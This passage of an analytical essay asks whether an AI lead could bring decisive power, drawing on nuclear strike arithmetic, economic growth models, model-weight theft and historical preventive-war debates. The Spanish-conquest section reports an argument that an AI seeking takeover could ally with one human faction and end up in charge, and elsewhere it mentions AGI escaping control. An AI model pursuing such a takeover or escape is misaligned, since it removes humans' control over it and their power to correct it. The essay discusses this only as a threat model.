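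The attacker also needs a complete list of targets. The Pentagon's December 2025 report, quoted in Schneider's *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026), put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates 620 warheads for January 2026, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). If SIPRI's estimate is right, an attacker that destroyed every warhead on a list of 600 would still leave China with 20.

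The News reports SIPRI's estimate that Russia and the United States each have more than 1,700 deployed warheads, and DW gives its estimate of about 60 assembled warheads for North Korea. Here is what a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave on average, and how many would get through a defence that stopped 90% of the rest:

| Target | Warheads before the strike | Left after the strike | Left after missile defence |
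|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, deployed only | 1,700 | 85 | 8.5 |
| China | 620 | 31 | 3.1 |
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | 0.3 |

These are rough upper limits on the retaliation, because some warheads are in storage, some cannot reach the attacker, and some crews might never receive an order. But Russia's full stockpile has thousands of warheads, and weapons on submarines are more likely to survive than the average weapon.

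The table helps explain why Pimpale puts so much weight on missile defence. Against China's 31 surviving warheads, a defence with a 99% chance of stopping each one would stop them all about 73% of the time, if failures were independent. At 99.9%, it would do so about 97% of the time. An attacker with a 99.9% defence could rely on a much less effective first strike, but no country has a defence close to that good.

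Whether three nuclear explosions would be "acceptable" is a political question. Winter-Levy describes a long-running debate between experts who think any substantial retaliation makes victory meaningless and others, including many in the US government, who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The second group is right that the difference matters once a war is under way. But a president probably wouldn't choose to lose two cities to use an AI lead unless the alternative looked even worse.

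### What would change each side's mind

Fearon's side would have a weaker case if a navy used AI to track all of its own missile submarines for months while their crews did everything they could to escape. Its case would also be weaker if interceptors became much cheaper than the warheads and decoys they had to stop, and worked against large salvos whose design the defenders did not know in advance. If a team used AI to break into a faithful copy of its own country's isolated command network, including every backup, that would be far better evidence than another success against a simulated company.

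Pimpale and those who agree should become less confident if AI took over most aerospace engineering but satellites and interceptors still cost nearly as much as before. They should also become less confident if, in exercises, a team with older AI and cheap decoys kept fooling a team with the best AI available. If submarine crews learned within months to evade each new detection method, a large research lead would be worth much less than Pimpale expects.

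Governments would keep many of these results secret, so outsiders might have to rely on indirect signs, such as what a country builds. On present evidence, Fearon has the better case when the rival is well prepared and has its own advanced AI, a description China nearly fits. Pimpale's case is considerably stronger when the rival has a small arsenal and no AI industry. In both cases, the leader would need to stay ahead for the years it takes to build satellites, drones and interceptors, and the United States currently leads China by months.

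## Whether the lead would last long enough to matter

A leader that is far ahead but expects its rivals to catch up soon has a reason to use force quickly, as in the closing-window argument. If it expects to stay far ahead, it can demand concessions year after year, or keep growing until its rivals no longer matter, so it may get what it wants without force. A leader that never gets far ahead might be unable to overpower anyone, even if a six-month lead lasts a decade and makes its companies very rich.

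How large an advantage an eight-month lead gives depends on how fast research output is growing. Suppose two countries double their output on the same schedule, with one eight months behind the other. The leader produces 1.26 times as much research as its rival if output doubles every two years, and 256 times as much if it doubles every month.

### When a lead feeds on itself

The RAND economist Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies, a leader and a follower, once AGI can do any work that people do. The model tracks three gaps between them:

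- *x*, the technology gap, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- *z*, the deployment gap, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- *h*, the hardware gap, is how much more computing infrastructure the leader has.

The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the two sides are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. When investment responds quickly to new opportunities, *x* and *z* add up to the gap in income. When it responds slowly, the model also includes a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories.

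At first the leader has a temporary head start. Once that ends, and if there is enough hardware for everyone, the gaps change each year like this:

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

λ₁ and λ₂ are normally negative, because followers copy the leader's technology and eventually use AI as widely. β is how much the leader improves its AI by using it widely and learning from the results. ρ is how much better AI leads to wider use. With λ₁ and λ₂ both negative, the lead feeds on itself if

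βρ > λ₁λ₂.

For example, suppose each gap would shrink by about 18% a year on its own, so λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10% a year, even though followers copy as fast as in the first case.

λ₁ can also be positive, so that the technology gap widens by itself. This is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

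A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, run more AI and learn more from it. The lead then grows if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ), where μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware and λ₃ is how the hardware gap changes on its own. Suppose λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and β is 0.3. The lead fades if μ is 0.05, which corresponds to putting about 5% of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, and grows if μ is 0.1, or about 10% of GDP.

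Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and most other values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it could spend more on hardware in one year than the follower earns in nine years.

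In the remaining runs, the lead was self-reinforcing but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. So even a self-reinforcing lead can give the leader little advantage to use against rivals.

A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more likely. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs reached that gap with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. The share of runs in which the lead faded hardly changed. In this model, an extra year of head start makes a growing lead larger but has little effect on whether the lead grows.

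These percentages depend on the range of λ₁ that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which guaranteed that about five-eighths of the runs would have an intelligence explosion. The top of that range depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software research would be unavailable to rivals. Someone who expects rivals to copy nearly everything would choose a lower top value and get far fewer runs with extreme gaps.

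Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. These took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the rest usually took longer. A leader might therefore need years of growth before it could dominate its rivals through wealth alone, which would give them time to respond.

Sytsma tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and its access to hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Even the 93% may be too high, because a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would need some control over the leader's supplies to carry out these measures.

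The model also leaves out war, alliances and loss of control over AI, and keeps the strength of each feedback constant. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as they fell further behind, a gap that grows forever in the model would instead level off, though it could still be very large.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Economies today grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3% a year and one is twice as large, it will stay twice as large. AGI could change this because a country could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

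A simple equation for this kind of growth is d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*², where *Y* is the size of the economy. Here is what happens to two economies that start at 1 and 0.5:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always one unit of time behind, but the ratio between them grows enormously. Davidson gives a more realistic example. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

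In the equation, output becomes infinite at time 1, so real growth would have to slow before then. The follower could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless the leader had already taken something it could keep. Davidson gives the example of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

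The leader would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else. If it had less, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise this to around 70%, because Britain's share grew eightfold around the industrial revolution. This is weak support, since his figures cover 1500 to 1900 and Britain's share rose only from 1% to 8%. His other route to a majority is more plausible, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

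Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. It would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Without such limits, he expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services to foreign firms, which own most of the world's factories. For example, American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, and those robots would then be in Germany.

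A government as divided as those in the RAND exercises might not manage to block such sales. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power could block them, and so could an alliance trying to leave authoritarian countries behind. The alliance would be extending today's controls on AI chips and would not have to attack anyone, but the countries it shut out would be unlikely to see permanent exclusion as peaceful competition.

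Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that could double their number every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. He thinks this unlikely, partly because he expects doubling to take about a year at first and partly because the company's government would have strong reasons to step in. But a company would be better than a country at refusing deals that helped its competitors.

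A commenter on Davidson's post argued that technology would spread too slowly for followers to catch up. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, rivals who took a year to take apart and copy a new machine would end up with one that was a century out of date. Spying would also get harder, because few or no humans would know the important secrets. The commenter thought even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

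Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, and that companies spread far more technology by selling and publishing than spies do by stealing. He was assuming that followers would have good AI of their own, while the commenter was assuming they would have none or much worse AI. Davidson then conceded that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, so followers might be unable to copy anything in time. But once the explosion ran out of easy improvements, the followers' AI would become about as good as the leader's, and they could still catch up if building the new factories took many years.

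So the disagreement is mostly about whether the leader could build a dominant physical economy before others had similar AI. Six months seems very short for that, since factories, mines and power stations take time to build even with excellent designs. The commenter's case is much stronger if the leader can stop others from getting similar AI for several years.

### Theft, imitation and open models

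A finished AI model is a large file. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warned that a country could spend trillions on its lead and lose it to a rival that copied the file. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to raise them to level 4 or 5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development and massive investment that companies have little incentive to make alone.

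In August 2026, CNAS advised the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China got it first. Whoever got AGI first, in any country, would face the risk of rivals doing the same.

But even a rival with the chips and skill to use a stolen model might not erase the lead with one theft. In Sytsma's model, a single theft would shrink the technology gap without changing the feedbacks, so a lead that had been growing would start to grow again. To prevent that, the rival would have to keep stealing, which would amount to making λ₁ more negative. A leader that improved its security after the first theft might lose only a few months of its lead.

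Followers can also catch up legally. OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better with more computing power to think, and Davidson believes the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if each improvement takes more resources than the one before, catching up will be easier than pulling ahead. However, AI that finds more efficient ways to train AI could offset that increase.

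Open-weight models show how fast followers catch up. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that also puts the lag at four months for Chinese open-weight models and describes them as drastically cheaper to use.

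The lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they already have. The study found the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

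Forecasts of catching up have been unreliable. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap within weeks. By late November, Ahmed was reporting that export controls and a crackdown on distillation had put pressure on Chinese companies, whose models risked falling further behind.

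There are early signs of the feedback that Sytsma calls β. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which is harder for the makers of downloadable models to collect. Interconnects also describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

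So far, followers have stayed months behind the leader, neither catching up nor falling much further behind. This is some evidence that diffusion is strong. But it would not be very reassuring if progress sped up sharply, because a follower could stay four months behind while the gap in capabilities became very large.

### From better AI to more power

The leader would also need time to turn better AI into power over other countries. Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over what people read and believe, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home. Some of these could leave the leader weaker than its rival, for example if its AGI escaped control or put millions of its citizens out of work.

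*Against racing to AGI* cites Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and doubt that a lead in AI would quickly bring military dominance. They think military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Weisiger adds that policymakers who share these doubts would have little reason to develop AGI in secret or fight a preventive war over it.

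Slow conversion does not necessarily shorten the leader's advantage, though. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to turn a new AI system into weapons, and its rival gets an equally good system eight months later and also needs 24 months. The leader would have the weapons in month 24 and the rival in month 32. The dangerous period, when only the leader has them, would start later but still last eight months.

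The delay helps a rival that can build faster. A rival that needed only 18 months would have its weapons by month 26, just two months after the leader. China might be such a rival, since Davidson thinks it could benefit if superintelligence requires a massive industrial build-out. A rival can also use the two years to copy the weapon's design or prepare a defence.

The leader also needs weapons that are much better than its rivals'. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the size of the gap matters more than who is first. If so, the evidence from 2026 suggests that today's lead of months would give the leader little usable advantage unless progress sped up sharply.

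A government might not know which kind of lead it has. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. Sytsma advises governments to watch how fast countries put AI to use, how much of their income they reinvest in hardware and how much their models improve through use, because these would show whether a lead was starting to reinforce itself. But measuring these changes would take months or years, and a government that believed its lead was about to vanish might not wait for the results.

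## What earlier holders of a military lead did

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its planners knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. This is the closest precedent for the opening case. Under Fearon's closing-window argument, a leader in that position has a reason to attack, yet the United States never did. This could mean that leaders hold back even when they could win, or only that the United States could not have won without heavy losses. Records from the time help show which explanation is right.

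### The atomic monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly was a limited military advantage. According to *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study for the US Air Force, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. In December 1946 it had 30 bombers that could carry them, and crews sent to many Soviet targets would not have had enough fuel to return. Planners relied mainly on prewar maps and wartime German intelligence. President Truman did not get a formal briefing on the stockpile until April 1947, and its small size shocked him.

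The United States first tried to trade its monopoly on atomic bombs for international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, and by the end of the year the talks had reached deadlock. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while its rival was still armed, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before it could check anything.

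Meanwhile, American officers were planning to win an atomic war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of plans that all began with a fast bombing campaign against Soviet industry. After the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, an evaluation board of scientists and officers advised the country to be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to the White House with the paragraphs containing this advice in brackets for the president to consider carefully, but preventive war never became official policy.

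### The people who wanted to attack first

Some of the best-informed Americans wanted to use the country's atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, told Congress in January 1946 that the two acceptable outcomes were an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or exclusive American and allied supremacy. In 1948, staff and students at the Air War College concluded that using weapons of mass destruction before the Soviet Union had them seemed to be the only lasting route to security.

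Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the United States to press the Soviet Union to accept international control and to threaten war if it refused. He thought the threat would probably work, but was prepared for war if it did not. He dropped the idea after the Soviet Union got the bomb, denied in the 1950s that he had ever supported it, and admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, groups Russell with Winston Churchill as people whose logic pointed to preventive war. RAND separates them, listing Churchill among the most hawkish advocates of war and Russell among those who wanted to compel Moscow to change course. The distinction matters for AI because a leader might make a threat it hopes never to carry out and then find that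 its rival refuses to give in.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was blunter. According to *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary, he asked why, if the United States was going to bomb the Soviet Union at five o'clock, it should not do so at one. He reportedly said this in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, when the United States still had superiority but no longer a monopoly.

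The Soviet test of August 1949 did not immediately lead to more calls for war. Truman responded by speeding up bomb production, approving work on the hydrogen bomb and ordering a review of strategy. The review produced NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950. In it, his advisers emphatically rejected preventive war but wanted the United States to be ready to strike first if a Soviet attack was clearly on its way.

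The Korean War, which began that June, reopened the question. On 25 August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told a crowd in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a newspaper that, if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Truman reprimanded Matthews, and the Air Force removed Anderson from his post. Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, then sent Truman a plan to leave Korea, fight China from the air and sea, and bomb the Soviet Union with atomic weapons if it joined in, which Truman called "Top Secret malarky".

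Historians disagree about how close talk of preventive war came to becoming US policy. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, in *War for Peace* (1990), discuss alleged pressure for such a war during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. RAND finds no evidence that the officials usually named urged Truman to start one. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that worry about losing the US military advantage was much more common in Washington than the official rejections of preventive war suggest.

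Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, also disputes the usual reading of NSC-68 as a defensive document. He points out that the drafters wanted so large a military advantage that the United States could push Soviet power back without fighting, which they called "calculated and gradual coercion". Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with them. The restraint of the early 1950s was partly an accident of timing, since the new weapons took two years to arrive, and by then the officials most eager to use American superiority were about to leave office with the rest of the Truman administration.

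### Eisenhower comes back to the question

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and by that summer he had about 1,000 nuclear bombs. He set up Project Solarium, in which three teams of experts argued for different strategies towards the Soviet Union. The most aggressive team said that the American position would weaken with time and that the United States should accept the risk of a general war to reverse Soviet gains. The steering committee had suggested a fourth option, an ultimatum giving Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of war, but Eisenhower's senior advisers turned it down.

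The Soviet Union tested a much more powerful bomb that August. In a memo of 8 September to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, Eisenhower worried that an endless arms race would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war "at the most propitious moment". When Churchill raised the idea in December, Eisenhower replied that logically perhaps they ought to consider it. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet arsenal could threaten the American mainland. Eisenhower did not commit himself. A month later he asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight, adding that he had never raised the question as a joke.

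In 1954 Eisenhower spoke categorically against preventive war in public, as Rauch notes in *Learning From Ike*, but his speeches did not reveal that he was considering it. In January 1955 he approved a policy that ruled it out, and RAND concludes that he almost certainly never came close to choosing it. Today's leaders' public statements about how they would use an AI lead may be just as poor a guide to what they are considering.

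### Why the United States held back

American leaders had several reasons for restraint, and the reasons changed as the arsenal grew. Pentagon studies, which RAND summarises, give a good idea of what a president could have expected from an attack:

| | 1948–49 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| US bombs | 50 in July 1948 | About 2,000 |
| Soviet bombs | None until August 1949 | Between 190 and 426 |
| Expected Soviet casualties | 6 to 8 million | 77 million, 60 million of them killed |
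| Damage to Soviet industry | 30 to 40% of capacity | Almost total |
| Effect on the Soviet army | Could still advance quickly into Western Europe | Allies could hold Central Europe for one or two months |

**The United States had too few bombs.** The 1949 figures come from the Harmon committee, a group of senior officers who studied an attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to make the Soviet people more willing to fight and did not expect the government to surrender. The historian Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs assumed in their emergency war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. A separate study in January 1950 estimated that 70 to 85% of the bombers would reach their targets. At that rate, the 50 bombs of mid-1948 would have hit 35 to 42 places, about half the cities on the list.

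A commenter on KatjaGrace's post about decisive advantage suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by using its first few atomic bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, and would probably have responded to the loss of some cities by sending its army across the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's findings support the reply.

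The Soviet army in effect held Western Europe hostage, and the larger American arsenal of the 1950s did not change that. The 1955 study also found no high assurance that an attack would destroy the Soviet bombs. America's allies were afraid of being caught between the two sides, and Washington feared that they would declare themselves neutral.

Even people who thought the United States could win a war against the Soviet Union had no plan for governing it afterwards. Eisenhower once said, "The only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one," and he thought that occupying the Soviet Union would be far beyond American resources.

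**Moral objections.** The Office of Net Assessment report ranks the strong American aversion to starting wars as probably the most important explanation, and RAND also calls it the main obstacle. The best evidence is that most opponents did not know how few bombs there were, so they thought the United States was much stronger than it was and still opposed an attack. Henry Stimson said that Americans would be "terribly miscast" as conquerors. He had recommended using the bomb on Japan when he was secretary of war, so he was clearly objecting to starting a war rather than to any use of atomic bombs.

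But people also often give moral reasons for decisions that suit them anyway. Truman wrote in his memoirs that he had always opposed even the thought of preventive war. Gentile argues that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s, when planners thought mainly about how to win. Truman's treatment of Matthews and Anderson is better evidence than his memoirs, because he had to act while preventive war was still under debate.

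**Public opinion.** In July 1950, just after North Korea invaded South Korea, 14% of Americans told Gallup that the United States should declare war on the Soviet Union. In 1954, Gallup asked whether the country should attack while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs. Fewer than 14% agreed and 75% disagreed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy also cites leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate a first strike.

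**The belief that time was on America's side.** VPM's *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006) credits Truman and the diplomat George Kennan with predicting that the Soviet Union would eventually crumble on its own. Kennan also thought Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. Anyone who believed both had little reason to fear the end of the American nuclear monopoly, because a rival's political system can decay even as its arsenal grows. Many in Washington, including the most aggressive Solarium team, did not believe them, so these beliefs can explain the presidents' choices better than they explain the mood of the government.

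A shortage of American bombs and the threat from the Soviet army are enough to explain why the United States did not attack before 1950. By 1955 it could have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial country, but by then it would have risked losing Western Europe and some of its own cities. There was never a year when it could probably have won without heavy losses. The American monopoly is therefore useful evidence of how leaders act when using a large advantage would bring heavy losses, but it provides very little evidence of what a leader would do with what Delaney calls an overwhelming advantage.

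The United States also found it hard to get its way by threats. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had any atomic bombs. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) argues that leaders with nuclear superiority in later crises found it irrelevant at best and at worst a dangerous source of pressure. In the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, Kennedy had far more warheads than Khrushchev but still secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues the opposite in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), and he can point out that Khrushchev made the larger concession. But that concession fell far short of the submission that a decisive advantage should bring.

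### The debate over China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s the United States faced a much weaker rival, China, which was close to testing its first nuclear bomb. President Kennedy thought China's leader, Mao Zedong, might be too fanatical to deter. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said China was years away from becoming a nuclear power.

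At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. They replied in December, after Kennedy's death, that it was feasible, but recommended considering nuclear weapons instead. In April 1964, Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the political costs and risks of a strike. The United States also could not be sure it had found all the production sites, so China might build a bomb within a few years even after a strike.

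Henry Rowan of the Defense Department thought this was far too optimistic. He proposed a limited air attack on two key installations, which he hoped would delay China by two to five years. He warned that a Chinese bomb might push India to build one and that China could have a crude intercontinental missile within 15 years. Others asked what would happen if Egypt followed the American example and bombed Israel's nuclear facilities.

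On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation that the United States ask whether the Soviet Union would join an attack on China's nuclear sites, rather than attack alone. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, raised the matter over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, who avoided the subject. China tested its bomb on 16 October, and talk of a strike stopped. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites, but the Americans were no longer interested.

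Rowan was right about India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974, but China did not use its bomb to conquer its neighbours. The case adds to the Soviet one because China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons in 1964. The United States still held back, largely because it was unsure of finding every target and expected an attack to cause it serious political damage while delaying China's programme by only a few years.

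Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) gives more weight to the presidents themselves. It argues that the beliefs leaders hold about nuclear proliferation and about a particular adversary before taking office strongly affect whether they consider a preventive strike. Kennedy and Johnson faced the same Chinese nuclear programme, and Kennedy was much more alarmed. The comparison is suggestive, but the two presidents' situations also differed. Kennedy never had to make the final decision on a strike, and Johnson was deciding seven weeks before an election in which he was running as the safer candidate.

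### When stronger states did attack

Other leaders have attacked nuclear programmes, almost always to stop a state that did not yet have the bomb:

- In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. The United States joined in condemning the raid at the United Nations. Iraq then started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium.
- In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor in eastern Syria after President George W. Bush had declined to do it. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.
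- Stuxnet, the computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009–10. Iran replaced them.
- In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists. The United States joined in on 22 June by bombing three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed two days after the US strikes. US forces were in action in Iran again by early 2026.

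These attacks, which range from sabotage to open war, show that leaders will use force to stop a weapon that does not exist yet. They also show how hard it is to stop a weapons program for good. After the 2025 strikes, international inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iraq's scientists kept their expertise after the Osirak raid, and scholars disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq down or made it try harder.

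*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines when states attack other countries' nuclear programmes. It uses yearly data from 1941 to 2000 on pairs of countries in which one had a nuclear programme that the other might want to stop. The data include attacks that were seriously considered as well as those carried out, so they cover cases like the American debate over China. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had previously fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

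If the United States led in AI, its relationship with China would score fairly high on all three measures. The two countries fought in Korea, though more than 70 years ago, and China is an autocracy whose interests often conflict with America's. But attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, so a few cases can strongly affect the statistics. The dataset also concerns states trying to get nuclear weapons, which China has had for six decades. The factors that led Israel to bomb Iraq might not lead any state to bomb a country that can destroy cities in return.

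### The Spanish conquests

Some people who expect AI to bring sudden dominance prefer the much older example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post argued that a small group with better technology had beaten millions, and that doing so twice showed it was not luck.

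Other commenters objected that disease explains much of the Spaniards' success. Smallpox killed a large share of the people in the Aztec capital during the war, and an epidemic had helped start a civil war among the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Tens of thousands of local allies also joined Cortés against the Aztecs, expecting to be better off afterwards.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, answered in the same thread that an AI trying to take over would also have human allies. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward. This is a good answer to the objection about allies, since the Spaniards won partly by recruiting them, but it does not address disease. Kokotajlo's later essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), adds the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized major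 ports around the Indian Ocean from 1507 to 1515 without a comparable advantage from disease. The great inland states of India and Persia survived, however, so better ships apparently allowed a small force to control trade but were not enough to conquer an empire.

The conquests also differ from the atomic monopoly in who made the decision. Cortés sailed against the wishes of the governor of Cuba, and the Spanish king learned of the expedition after it had begun. Cortés's men expected to get rich, and the Aztecs had no way to strike back at Spain. Governments far from the fighting may be cautious, but they do not always control the people who have the advantage. For AI, the closest parallel is a company or faction that acts before its government can stop it.

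### What carries over to AI

If these cases are a guide, a country that leads in AI is most likely to attack a weaker state whose project it can find and whose retaliation it can withstand. It would probably start with hacking or a limited strike. The American experience with the Soviet Union is better evidence about a confrontation with China or Russia, and it suggests that the leader would hold back as long as its rival could retaliate.

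An AI project is in some ways easier to attack than a nuclear programme. Large data centres use a lot of power and are visible from space, whereas planners in 1964 could not be sure where all of China's nuclear facilities were. But a rival can copy a trained model and hide it elsewhere, which it could not do with a reactor. Bombing the data centre could therefore delay the programme and then result in a better-hidden one, as bombing Osirak did.

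AI could also remove several obstacles that held back Truman and Eisenhower. It might provide the intelligence they lacked, produce weapons quickly and supply machines to police a defeated country. The moral objection might weaken too. Dulles said no man should decide that humanity would benefit from "the killing of tens of millions of people", but an attack by hacking might kill very few.

A lead in AI could grow much faster than the American nuclear arsenal did. That arsenal took seven and a half years to grow from two bombs to about 1,000, and in that time two presidents repeatedly heard the case for war and rejected it. If an intelligence explosion gave one side a comparable advantage within months, there might be time for only one such debate. Everyone had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. There has been no such demonstration of superintelligence, so the side ahead might be slow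 to use its lead and its rivals slow to fear it.

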